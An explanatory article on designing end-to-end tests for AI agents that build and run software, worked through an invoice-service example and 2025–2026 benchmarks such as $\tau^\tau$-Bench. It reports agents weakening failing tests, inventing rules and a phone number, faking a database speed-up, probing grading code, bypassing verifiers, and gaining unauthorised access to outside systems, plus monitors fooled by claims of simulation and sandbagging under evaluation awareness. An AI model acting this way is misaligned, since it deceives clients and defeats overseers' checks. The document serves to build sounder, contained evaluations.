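# Designing end-to-end tests of AI agents that build and operate software systems

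## What is an end-to-end test of an agent that builds and runs software?

An end-to-end test of an AI agent covers a whole job, from the client's written brief to a system in daily use. The job includes working out what the client needs, writing the program, deploying it (installing it where real data will reach it), monitoring it, repairing it when it breaks and telling the client how it is doing. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "end-to-end" to cover the work from requirements to delivery. If the agent also runs the software, the test must continue after delivery, because a program that works at handover can still fail later.

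An *agent* is a language model (a program such as Claude or GPT that generates text and code) together with the software, called the *harness*, that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The harness carries the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, and enforces limits on time and access. A test scores the model and harness together, so changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same. For this reason, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents rebuild existing programs, ran all nine models in the same deliberately minimal harness, with a limit of 1,000 steps and six hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the surrounding system.

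A *run* is one attempt at a task. A *build* is a run in which the agent makes one complete attempt to produce and deploy a system. Every build starts from the same brief. The *verifier* is the procedure that decides whether a run succeeded, such as a set of programmed checks, a second agent clicking through a finished website, or a person reading logs. Verifiers make mistakes, and a lenient one gives broken systems good scores.

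### The invoice service

Suppose a company asks an agent to build a service that reads supplier invoices from email and writes the supplier, amount and due date to a database. The agent must then run the service for a month and send a weekly report. The company receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 9,000 have standard layouts and 1,000 are unusual, such as scans of crumpled paper or invoices with two totals. This breakdown is a simple *operational profile*, which describes the kinds of input a system receives in use and how often each occurs. The system's *error rate* is the share of inputs it handles wrongly when they occur at the same frequencies as in use.

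When the service is ready, the agent reports 99% accuracy, measured on 100 invoices that it had used in development. The figure may be correct for those invoices, but it isn't an estimate of the error rate in use. There is little reason to expect 99% accuracy, or about 100 wrong invoices a month, once the service is running. The 100 invoices are not *held-out inputs*, which are test inputs that the agent never saw while building the system, and the agent may have kept adjusting the program until it got these particular invoices right. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 100 had unusual layouts.

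### The system, the conduct and the reports

The company has three separate things to worry about, and a single pass or fail would blur them.

One thing to test is the system that the agent delivers. Its quality doesn't depend on whether the agent keeps running after the work is done. A tester can feed the system invoices and compare the database with the correct answers, ignoring how the agent built it.

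The test also has to examine how the agent operates the system. Suppose that in the second week the email provider changes its login procedure and invoices stop arriving. The agent may notice within minutes or not at all. It may recover the missed invoices, enter some of them twice, or restore the service using a password it had no permission to use. The program itself may not reveal any of this, but the logs and the state of the database will. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes a small real case in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it through Apple's review into the App Store. The agent forgot where the correct credentials were and made up a phone number for the review process. A verifier that checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a pass and missed both errors. Development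 and submission cost about $25 of a total of roughly $1,000, and most of the rest was spent on monitoring the app's status.

A *false success report* is an agent's statement that work is done or verified when the record shows that it is not. A *silent error* is a wrong result that raises no alarm and appears in no report, such as a due date of 3 April stored in the database as 4 March. In Jarmak's 1,750 recorded attempts at 50 tasks by four models, one model submitted work in every attempt, but an independent check found that it had solved 44%. Submitting work is not quite the same as claiming that it is correct, but a client who treated each submission as a finished job would have been wrong more often than right. *DelegateEval* (2026), a scheme for evaluating platforms on which people set up agents to serve their clients, requires independent evidence for any claim of completion.

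A service can be stronger in one of these qualities and weaker in another, which can affect the buyer's choice. For example, an accounts department might well prefer a service that gets 3% of invoices wrong but lists nearly all of the doubtful ones in its weekly report to one that gets 1% wrong and flags nothing.

### Two levels of chance

If the company gives the same brief to the same agent twice, it will probably get two different programs. Language models usually choose each small piece of text partly at random, and each choice affects the ones after it. Setting the randomness to zero does not remove the variation, because small differences in the computing infrastructure also alter the output. Jarmak cites measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues on 60,000 recorded attempts to repair existing code. The attempts began to diverge within the first few percent of the generated text, and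 the score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Those were repairs, where the existing code narrows the options. An agent that starts from nothing has far more room to wander. When GPT-5.5 solved one of the tasks that Yang and colleagues had set, Lieret (2026) noted that it had written the program in C at one effort setting and in Python at another. (Two settings are not two repeats, so this is a suggestive example and not a clean measurement.)

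Each finished system's results then depend partly on chance in the inputs it receives. An ordinary program treats the same invoice the same way every time, so the variation comes from which invoices arrive. If the service calls a language model to read the invoices, as it well might, even the same invoice can produce different results on different days.

Suppose that nine builds in ten misread 1% of invoices, and that the tenth reads every ambiguous date as month first when the suppliers write the day first. If due dates fall evenly over the year, the tenth build gets the due date wrong on a little over a third of invoices. A tester who makes only one build has a 90% chance of missing the bad version. Running 10,000 invoices through a good build would measure that build more precisely, but would not show what the agent might produce next time. A company that plans to keep this one system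 mostly needs the more precise measurement, but one choosing an agent for its next fifty projects needs to know how much the builds differ, which only more builds can show.

### Capability and reliability

*Capability* is what an agent can do at least once under favourable conditions. *Reliability* is how consistently an agent or system does it across repeated attempts and realistic conditions. Pass@k measures capability as the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k measures reliability as the probability that all k succeed. The two are equal when k = 1 and diverge as k grows. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten runs, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten.

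A small set of published results shows the gap in practice. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for web applications. They made 63 runs, or three per task. The agent passed 20 of the tasks at least once, and it passed 58 of the 63 runs. Three of the five failures must belong to the task it never passed, so the other two fell on tasks it passed at least once. The agent therefore passed 19 tasks every time if those two failures were on the same task, or 18 if they were on different ones. The score for the same 63 runs is 95% if a task needs only one success, 92% if it is the share of runs passed, and 86 to 90% if a task must succeed every time.

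Which of these measures a client should care about depends on the consequences of a failure. If the company can commission five builds and has a verifier good enough to pick out a working one, pass@5 fairly describes its prospects. This doesn't apply to operating the software, because the company cannot run the month five times and keep the best one.

Whole systems also have many parts that must all work, which makes reliability harder to reach than the scores on individual checks suggest. Catasta (2026), in *ViBench 2.0*, had agents build 17 web products and checked them with 544 test plans, an average of 32 for each product. The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans in November 2026, yet they delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. That drop looks alarming but is roughly what one should expect: if each of 32 checks failed independently 2% of the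 time, only about 52% of builds would pass them all. (The two published figures are upper limits and may come from different models, so the comparison is loose.)

### From repairing one fault to delivering a service

Early tests of programming agents were much narrower. *SWE-bench* (2023) consists of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. For each problem, the model receives the existing code and a description of an issue, and must edit the code to resolve it. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on a subset of the problems that people had screened. OpenAI released that subset in August 2024 but had retired it by September 2026. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) treats the retirement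 as the most visible case of wider flaws in such tests, including wrong answer keys and problems that leak into the models' training data.

Even a perfect score on these tasks would have left most of the job untested. Somebody else has already designed the system and written nearly all of it, and nobody deploys the result. The verifier is a set of automated tests, and according to Kapoor and colleagues, the projects' maintainers would not accept most of the solutions that pass.

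Zeng and colleagues published a test in November 2025 in which the agent starts with no existing code. It gets a requirements document for one of 50 recent Python projects and writes the whole project. The best agents met about half of the requirements. They fell short mainly because they left requirements out and checked their own work poorly, rather than because they wrote faulty code. To keep the test repeatable, the researchers excluded any project that calls on outside services, so the test could not include a program that reads a company's mailbox.

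Yang and colleagues' 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to large programs such as FFmpeg, which converts video, and the database SQLite. The agent receives a working copy of the program and its user documentation, but no source code or internet access, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The hidden tests, a median of 770 per task, check only behaviour, so the agent can use any language and design. At the launch on 6 May 2026, no model passed every test on any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. By 12 May, Lieret had reported the first solved task, by GPT-5.5.

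This setting leaves out the difficulty of finding out what the client wants. An agent that is unsure what the program should do can run the original to check. The invoice company has no original, since the project would be pointless if a program already read its invoices correctly. The task also ends once the program is written, so the agent doesn't have to keep anything running.

A few months earlier, in January 2026, *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had extended the tests to DevOps, the combined cycle of developing and operating software. Its 700 or so tasks come from more than 30 Java and Go projects. They cover configuring and compiling a project, monitoring a running program for problems such as memory leaks, fixing faults, and writing tests for the fixes. A handful of tasks (14 by one count in the paper, 18 by another) chain all four stages together. The agents did much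 worse at monitoring than at compiling. But other people had written the software, and experts had planted the faults in 29 of the 34 monitoring tasks. An agent that runs its own invoice service has to cope with its own design mistakes, and nobody tells it that there is a fault to find.

Other tests from 2026 more closely resemble delivering a service to a client. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), agents build complete web applications from a written specification, and a second agent tries them out in a browser. Catasta adds a long series of feature requests, 241 across the 17 products, so that early design decisions can cause the agent problems later. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), the request is deliberately vague, and the agent can question a simulated customer for up to 30 rounds to find out what is missing.

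The benchmark most similar to the invoice case is probably *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), where the agent must build a working customer-service agent from a brief, the client's records and a technical description of the client's systems. One task includes 89 megabytes of records whose file names don't indicate their topic or importance. The benchmark grades the result on customer requests the builder has never seen, and its instructions include a warning that any scenarios the builder writes for itself are "local probes, not the final evaluation distribution". The same warning applies to the invoice case, where the agent measured 99% on its own development invoices.

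All four concentrate on the product at handover. *DelegateEval* covers a longer period, with separate evidence on how a service is created, on single episodes of service, and on service over a long period. However, it evaluates the platform on which people set up their agents, so a good result would not show that an agent working alone with a brief and a mailbox can build the invoice service, keep it running for a month and report on it truthfully.

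## How should the task and the test environment be set up?

To test an agent on the invoice job, the tester must write a brief, decide who will answer the agent's questions, supply a mailbox and a database, and decide what the agent may access or change. Each of these choices affects what the score means. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) makes most of them explicitly, so it is a good case to work through. In each task, an agent must build a customer-service agent for an airline, a retailer, a telecoms company or a bank. Below, the *builder* is the agent under test, and the *service agent* is the agent it builds.

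### Turning a business into a test

Shi and colleagues began with each company's written customer service policies. They split every policy into *atomic facts*, single statements that someone can check separately, such as the size of a fee. The airline's policy came to 85 facts and the bank's to 2,969.

Language models then wrote the kinds of records a business keeps and scattered the facts among them. For example, the bank's rule on cash-machine fees for one type of account appears in an email thread about a filing deadline. One employee asks what happens when a customer requests $200 but the machine runs out after $60. A colleague answers that the fee is 1% of the cash that came out, up to $2.50.

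The four companies' records total 2,868 files, including support transcripts, screenshots, slides and recorded meetings. Many contain no facts (60 of the 86 in one sample). The largest file of each type is supposed to be one of these, so that a builder cannot find the rules from file sizes. A program checks that each fact is in the intended record. Shi and colleagues also removed any amount, date or rule that neither a fact nor the company's database supported.

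The tester therefore has a complete answer key, and the builder gets only the disorganized files. The same method would work for invoices. The tester would turn the accounts department's rules into facts such as "a credit note reduces the amount due" and spread them over old emails and annotated scans. If the finished service broke a rule, the tester could check the logs to see whether the builder had ever opened the file that contained it.

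Some facts are missing from the files. In tasks with a *simulated client*, a language model plays a busy operations manager, and the builder can get these facts only by asking. The client directly answers questions about rules that no document contains, and says which version is current where documents disagree. For some rules that people often misread, it will only confirm or reject a reading that the builder proposes. It sends the builder back to the files for everything else, and it volunteers nothing. A program generates the client's instructions from the list of facts, so the tester knows exactly what the builder could have learned by asking.

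In 14 of the 53 tasks, the builder starts with existing code. Shi and colleagues produced this code by sampling attempts at the same job and keeping flawed ones, so its mistakes are genuine rather than invented for the test.

The service agent can reach the company's database only through an interface that the client owns, and in ten tasks this interface doesn't behave as documented. These *planted defects* come from a list of nine types. For instance, a field may arrive under the wrong name, or a booking may go through even though the reply is an error message. The defects occur at fixed points, so they recur when a run is repeated. The client knows about each defect but confirms it only if the builder reports what it saw. The client can't repair the defects, so the builder has to write code that copes with them.

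Each task also sets a budget for the average cost of a conversation and lists the models, usually about 20, that the service agent may use. A generous budget covers one of the strongest models throughout, while a tight one forces the builder to use small models or divide the work between models. Without a budget, the builder could give the whole policy to the strongest model listed, and the task would test little engineering.

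The builder has up to eight hours and no internet access. It can write practice conversations and run its service agent on them, but the evaluation stays hidden. After the builder submits its work, simulated customers contact the service agent with requests such as cancelling a flight or disputing a fee. A conversation passes if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the right information.

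### Scoring and results

The score for a build is

$$S = \max(0,\ R - p), \qquad p = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c - b}{b}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the share of the hidden conversations that the service agent passes. The penalty $p$ is the fraction by which the average cost of a conversation, $c$, exceeds the budget, $b$. A service agent that passes 60% of conversations and costs 20% more than the budget scores 60% − 20% = 40%. One that costs twice the budget always scores zero.

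In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness scored highest, at 23.9%. GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's Codex harness scored 22.0%. Each configuration made only one build per task, so the 1.9-point gap is too small to rank them.

| Company | Atomic facts | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | Expert-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 85 | 6 | 55.9% | 82.3% |
| Retailer | 119 | 6 | 72.8% | 84.0% |
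| Telecoms | 155 | 6 | 48.2% | 93.8% |
| Bank | 2,969 | 35 | 5.9% | 79.8% |
| All tasks | 3,328 | 53 | 23.9% | 82.2% |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Two thirds of them concern the bank, where the builders did very badly. Claude Opus 5 scored 24% overall but averaged 59% on the 18 tasks for the other three companies, and it would have scored about 46% if the four companies had counted equally. Read as the chance that an agent can build a working customer service, the 24% reflects the mix of tasks as much as the agent's ability.

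One of the benchmark's designers built the reference agents from the answer key, with help from a model. The agents' 82.2% score therefore shows that good solutions exist within the budgets, but not how well a human developer would do with only the files and the client. Sierra, the customer-service software company behind the benchmark, links to a public leaderboard, and newer models may score higher than the September figures.

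### Why the builders fell short

Shi and colleagues found in the logs that the builders searched the files but hardly read them, and that most failures were not ordinary coding errors. On tasks covering the whole bank, each builder opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700 files and otherwise relied on keyword searches. The resulting service agents passed about 1% of conversations. Keyword search works well on program code, where a function keeps the same name everywhere, but an employee can state a rule in an email without using any of the words the builder searches for.

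The builders also seldom asked questions. Messages to the client made up 0.3% of their actions. One builder searched three times for a missing memo, decided that the gap was "inherent to the task", and submitted its work, although the client would have supplied the figure. In tasks with a client, builds in which the builder asked nothing averaged 0.16, and those in which it asked four or more questions averaged 0.50. This doesn't prove that asking helped, since the builders that asked more may have been better in other ways or had easier tasks.

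The brief may have contributed to the problem. Shi and colleagues print the main instructions for one of the tasks that involve a client. These instructions tell the builder to treat the supplied folder "as the inventory of available materials" and don't mention that the client can answer questions. The builder did have a tool for talking to the client, and the folder included a separate file on how the engagement works. A good contractor would have asked anyway, but a tester who wants to measure whether an agent asks the right questions should first make sure it knows it is allowed to ask.

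The builders noticed the planted defects that produced visible errors but missed the ones that didn't. Every builder noticed when a booking went through and then returned an error, but none noticed that search results continued on further pages. An invoice service could easily fail in the same way if the email provider returned only the first 100 messages. On busy days, the service would miss the rest without any error.

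The builders treated inherited code in almost the opposite way to the business records. They read all of it but replaced most of it without running it first. No builder discovered that two of the airline's starting versions would have scored 12% and 36% unchanged. Twenty-one builds exceeded the budget, and for ten of them the penalty wiped out a positive score. More often, the service agents spent only about half of what they were allowed, when a stronger model might have done better.

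The most useful finding for testers is that a builder's own tests can miss the same rules that its system misses. In one retail task, the builder, GPT-5.6-sol, wrote ten practice conversations, fixed an interface defect that one of them exposed, passed all ten and submitted its work after 18 minutes. The service agent it built then scored 59.7% on the hidden conversations. An agent with that score would pass ten randomly chosen hidden conversations less than 1% of the time. The practice conversations were not a random sample, because the builder could test only the rules it had found, and it had asked the client about just two of the 19 facts that the client held.

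Some builders made this worse. In six runs, all in the Kimi Code harness, the builder weakened a failing test instead of repairing the service agent. Another builder could not find a document that the files mentioned, so it made up the missing rule, wrote a test for it and adjusted the agent until the test passed. Neither behavior can raise the hidden score, but both would make a progress report look better than it should.

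### How much to specify and what feedback to allow

A detailed brief tests whether the agent can implement someone else's design. If the brief is vague, the agent must also find out what the client needs, but reasonable people may then disagree about whether the result is right. Shi and colleagues avoid most of this problem by keeping the specification complete but hidden. Every fact is in a file or in the client's instructions, so the builder could have found out about any rule that the service agent breaks.

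Small changes to the brief can affect the score more than the choice of model. In a controlled experiment on the telecoms tasks, Shi and colleagues added a one-line hint about how to organise the service agent, and the score rose from 31% to 67%. Across the whole benchmark, the best and worst configurations differ by nine points. Testers should therefore settle the brief's wording before the first build, use it for every agent and publish it with the results.

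There is much less reason to be vague about limits on what the agent may do than about requirements. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a test of repairing live systems, cites work by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents overstepped a boundary in 56 to 68% of runs when their instructions were underspecified. If nobody told the invoice agent not to email suppliers, it is hard to tell afterwards whether emailing one was misconduct or initiative.

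The tester also has to choose how much feedback the agent gets. Unlimited access to the scored inputs risks the problem behind the 99% in the invoice example. With no feedback, the agent has only its own tests, which have blind spots. As a compromise, five of the tasks that Shi and colleagues set let the builder run its service agent once on a sample of the evaluation traffic and read the transcripts. This resembles the pilot that a sensible company would insist on. However, the sample stays in the scored set, so part of the evaluation in those tasks is no longer strictly held out. The invoice tester could avoid this by running the pilot on 200 invoices that do not count towards the final result.

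Before running the test, the tester should check that the task itself works. Fu and colleagues require that a known correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails. They also use other agents to look for unfair flaws and ways to cheat. These checks take time, but skipping them can leave many tasks faulty. Shi and colleagues build on an earlier, widely used test of airline customer service that had 50 tasks. A Princeton results page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known faults in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

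### What a simulated client leaves out

A simulated client costs little to run, can be used for as long as needed and gives every builder the same information, but it is also far easier to deal with than a real one. In the test that Shi and colleagues built, the client can always state the current rule, is always available and has requirements that never change. They point out that real projects have several stakeholders who disagree, and some requirements that nobody has written down. Part of the job is noticing gaps in the specification, and their test can't measure this because they designed the specification without any.

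Later work has made the client's side more complicated. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, describes SWE-CoWork, a test published in November that places an agent in a simulated software company. Each of its 101 assignments comes with 26 simulated colleagues, whose requirements are scattered and sometimes conflict. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of assignments. (As with Catasta's web products, some of this drop would occur even with a perfectly clear brief.)

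Simulated customers raise a similar problem. Those in Shi and colleagues' test follow a script closely, never make up information and stay until the agent has finished the job. Real customers misremember their order numbers and leave halfway through. The agent and the simulated customer are also both language models, which may communicate more easily with each other than with an irritated person typing on a phone. For the invoice service, the tester can at least use real past invoices rather than generated ones, and have an accounts clerk play the client in a few builds. If the agent does much worse with the clerk than with the simulation, the simulated scores are too high.

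### Permissions and human help

The permissions an agent should have depend on what the tester wants to learn. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know the most that an agent could do, so in their app experiment they gave it administrator rights and screen control on a virtual Mac, and its own email account. Setting this up took eight hours of human work. Fu and colleagues vary access by task. In the most restricted tasks, the agent can use only a few diagnostic and repair commands. In others, it gets limited access to the machines running the application, or can change the source code and rebuild the program.

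Giving an agent wide permissions removes obstacles unrelated to skill, but it also removes part of the real job, which is working within limited access. A company that would never give an employee administrator rights over its mail system learns little about how an agent would perform there from a test in which the agent had those rights. The invoice agent should probably have the same permissions as a contractor, who could read one mailbox and write to one database but not make payments.

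The tester must also decide when people may step in. Kapoor and colleagues allow help with incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, and log every intervention. Such a log is needed to separate the agent's work from its helpers'. They also told the agent which kinds of help were acceptable, because otherwise it might have avoided asking even when it should.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

According to Jarmak, a pass supports a claim about capability only if the task matches the intended work, the checker rejects wrong answers, and the agent was not exposed to the solution in training, through the harness, or during the run.

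Leaks through training data are the hardest to prevent, because the tester rarely knows what a model was trained on. The airline and retail policies behind $\tau^\tau$-Bench were already public, so Shi and colleagues renamed the companies and replaced every policy value, then updated the database, files and evaluation to match. An agent that recalls the old baggage fee will now get it wrong. They kept the telecoms and banking values because they saw far less sign that models had memorised them. They are also keeping a second set of 53 tasks private. Fu and colleagues put new faults into public applications. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies that had never published it. Private material gives better protection, but outsiders cannot check the tasks for mistakes.

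None of these methods prevents models from training on similar tasks. For example, a set of airline rules may be new to a model that has already practised on thousands of other sets of rules. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, and that some platforms are used for both.

The harness can also leak answers, even if the model does not cheat. In December 2025 a leaderboard for the earlier airline test, *TAU-bench Airline*, withdrew one agent's results because the agent's harness contained examples from the test set.

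During the run, the agent may look for the answers. Shi and colleagues found what they call "cheating-adjacent" attempts in 17 to 42% of runs, depending on the harness. Agents searched for hidden evaluation data or tried to read the grading code. No attempt succeeded, because the environment contained no answers. Keeping answers out of the environment is much better protection than telling the agent not to look. Fu and colleagues also route all network traffic through a *proxy*, a computer that allows connections only to approved destinations. The agent can install ordinary software packages but cannot reach the sites where the test applications' original code is public. If an agent has open internet access, no later check can determine whether it succeeded through skill or by finding a published solution, and the supply of published solutions keeps growing.

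### Containing the test

Network limits also protect everyone outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises, where the task was to break into a fictional target and the models ran without the safeguards of the released versions. An agent that builds an invoice service is much less likely to do this.

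The mistakes in the set-up, though, were ordinary ones that could happen in any test. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic found the first three cases only when it reviewed 141,006 past runs, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

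In its July account, Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need to be as secure as any other system its models run in. Its later guidance for outside testers, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), recommends several barriers so that one mistake isn't enough to cause harm. The environment has no internet connection by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation instead of trusting the configuration file. A monitor watches the agent's actions and network traffic and can end the run.

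Testers should confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that cannot finish by the intended route will often look for another. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the barrier fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and the agent may start to doubt whether anything it sees is real.

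Instructions can't replace barriers because, as Jarmak points out, the damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach, and a warning in the prompt doesn't limit that. Monitors can also fail. In Anthropic's trials, monitors that reviewed a model's written reasoning after the event missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's argument that its environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor for the invoice test should therefore check where data is going, regardless of the reasons the agent gives.

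The invoice agent could run behind a proxy that allows connections only to the test mailbox, the database and the model provider. The invented suppliers should have email addresses that cannot belong to a real business. Some tests need real outside systems, as Kapoor and colleagues' did. They held two dry runs that stopped before Apple's submission and review process, and during the full run they checked on the agent once a day. That wasn't often enough to catch the made-up phone number, and they plan to monitor future agents more actively.

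### Agents that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, cited by Fu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Testers have responded in two opposite ways.

Fu and colleagues try to remove clues that the agent is being tested. Their instructions have no special formatting and avoid the stylistic habits of AI-written text. They contain only the time limit, how to submit, and the information needed for the job. The applications are also realistic, because an obviously artificial system would reveal the test even if the instructions sounded natural.

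Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was in an evaluation. They think hiding this is "increasingly a lost cause", especially for a group that publishes its plans on the internet, where future agents can read them. They also argue that the agent's awareness doesn't matter much when testing capability, because an agent that completes the task has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time.

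That argument holds for successes but is weaker for failures, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. It also doesn't extend to how often an agent behaves in a certain way, since an agent that knows its mistakes are being counted may check its work more carefully than usual. Kapoor and colleagues say the concern is most acute in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Telling the agent that it is being tested is therefore sound when the question is whether it can build the invoice service. If the company wants to know how often the agent exceeds its permissions or hides a failure, removing the clues that it is in a test is better, provided that this works.

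A model that treats its environment as simulated may also behave worse in a test than it would in real use. Anthropic recreated parts of the 2026 incidents as simulated tests, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of cases, but only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these rates imply for real systems. Because the bias can run in either direction, a tester cannot treat the measured rate as a lower or an upper limit on the rate in real use.

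For the invoice service, it would make sense to use both approaches at different stages. While the agent builds the system, the tester can tell it that it is being evaluated and which kinds of help are allowed. The month of operation can then start as ordinary work, with firm limits and no statement that the invoices are fake. Afterwards, the tester should search the logs for remarks about being tested and separately report the runs that contain them. A lack of such remarks is only weak evidence that the agent believed the job was real, because models do not write down everything that affects their behavior.

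## How can a tester tell whether the finished system works?

When the agent hands over the invoice service, nobody has read its code. Programs built from the same brief differ, so a test that calls a particular function inside one might not run on another. The tester therefore has to use *black-box testing*, which means ignoring the code, using the system as its users would, and checking the results.

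Dementyev and Turner (2026), in *The Agents on Rails Files*, arrived at the same approach for Agents on Rails, the project behind Kryukov and Petrov's 63 runs. The early tasks told the agent how its code had to fit into the application, so ordinary Rails tests could grade them. Many later tasks ask for a complete application and describe only the product. Nobody can write Rails tests for screens that don't exist yet, so the verifier uses a web browser, or sends requests over the network if the brief defines them. These checks work whatever language the application is written in, and Dementyev and Turner ran the same ones on versions written in Rust.

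### Fixing the outer interface

A black-box test still needs a few details of the system to be fixed in advance. In *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026), agents built copies of commercial web products, such as the scheduling tool Calendly and the online shop system Shopify. The specifications fix how to start the application, where it listens for requests, what it must store permanently and, in detail, which requests it must answer, but leave the rest to the agent.

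For the invoice service, the brief would specify the mailbox, the database table and column names, the date format, and the command that starts the service. Anything the verifier relies on has to be in the brief. If a test checks for the due date in a column that the brief never named, working services will fail along with broken ones. The tester should leave the rest of the design open. Ruby on Rails (2026) describes its hidden tests as checking only behaviour, so an improvised fix passes just as a conventional one does.

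A tester can specify a system's data in advance more easily than its screens, because a brief rarely names every button and two good designs may take the user through different steps. Chauhan and colleagues therefore have a second agent operate each finished product in a browser, working from screenshots, and judge whether a user could complete the required tasks. This agent can find a button whatever its label, but it is also a language model and can misjudge what it sees.

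### Checking the data and the side effects

In one test of the invoice service, the tester might email an invoice with a random amount, wait, and then read the database. There should be exactly one new row with the right values, the older rows should be unchanged, and the service should not have emailed anyone. The tester might then send the same invoice again, which should not create a second debt, and restart the service to check that the row is still there.

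A tester who checks only the screen or only the stored data can miss failures. In August 2026, Chauhan and colleagues checked both in 288 builds, three by each of eight models for each of 12 products. GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot, a product for tracking sales, passed about 85% of the checks that sent requests directly to the program but only about 14% of those in the browser, because users could not reach the features. In GPT-5.6 Sol's builds, some actions appeared to succeed on the screen, but the stored data was wrong or had not changed.

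How the tester combines the two results also matters. Chauhan and colleagues give them equal weight, so a product with 85% and 14% would score about 50% even though hardly anyone could use it. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that Chauhan and colleagues extended, takes the lower score instead. That seems better for a client who needs a usable product.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score, at 74%, but across all models the failures were concentrated in each product's main function. In 22 of 24 Shopify copies, two customers who bought the last item at the same moment both received a confirmed order. In 16 of 24 Calendly copies, two people could book the same slot, and 18 offered appointments in the hour that clocks skip in spring. The builds passed 79% of the login tests, so a tester who logs in, looks around and creates a few records will greatly overestimate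 how well the system works. The invoice service needs tests with two emails arriving at once, impossible dates and credit notes, but these wouldn't show how it performs under weeks of continuous traffic.

The amount in the invoice test also needs to be random so that the system can't predict it. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed its tests. The program no longer stored the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so it could calculate the expected answers instead.

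### Keeping the agent away from the grading

A verifier has to run the agent's program, so the program can interfere with the verification. In *Agents on Rails*, Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) hide the test file from the agent, but they point out that an agent could still rewrite the command that runs the tests so that every test appears to pass. Their harness therefore restores the existing tests, the commands and the test settings from a snapshot taken before the agent started.

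*Multi-step SWE* (2026), in which agents keep extending their own code, takes more precautions. Its verifier rebuilds the program from source, in case a prebuilt file in the workspace didn't come from that source. It runs the program under an account that can't read the expected answers or write the score, and it stops all the agent's processes before calculating the result.

Desai and colleagues audited 1,300 runs on 20 long programming tasks and found that agents do try to cheat. In their audit, published in June 2026, the agent took at least one step towards cheating in 13.8% of the runs, and in 10.2% (132 runs) it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the verifier. The rate depended heavily on the model. It was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

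None of the 132 earned credit, but the audit could only find bypasses that left traces in the logs or set off an alarm in the verifier. Nobody knows how many others there were or whether any worked.

### Testing the verifier

The two checks that Fu and colleagues run on their repair tasks also apply to whole systems, and Desai and colleagues require both. First, a reference solution, meaning a system that experts have built and believe to be correct, must pass. If it fails, the tests are too strict or the environment is broken. Second, an agent that does nothing must fail, since otherwise the verifier isn't checking the work. Chauhan and colleagues also require the reference to score 100% in three separate gradings, which helps catch a verifier whose result changes from one day to the next.

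These checks take little effort, and there is no good reason to skip them. But they cover only the extremes, and most of what agents submit falls in between. The tester also needs versions that look good but are broken. In *mutation testing*, the tester takes a working system, introduces one fault at a time, and checks whether the verifier detects it. Dementyev and Turner list a form of this for user interfaces among their techniques. For the invoice service, one broken version could swap the day and the month, another could enter duplicates, and a third could lose its data on restart. If the version with swapped dates passes, the test set probably has too few invoices dated in the first twelve days of a month.

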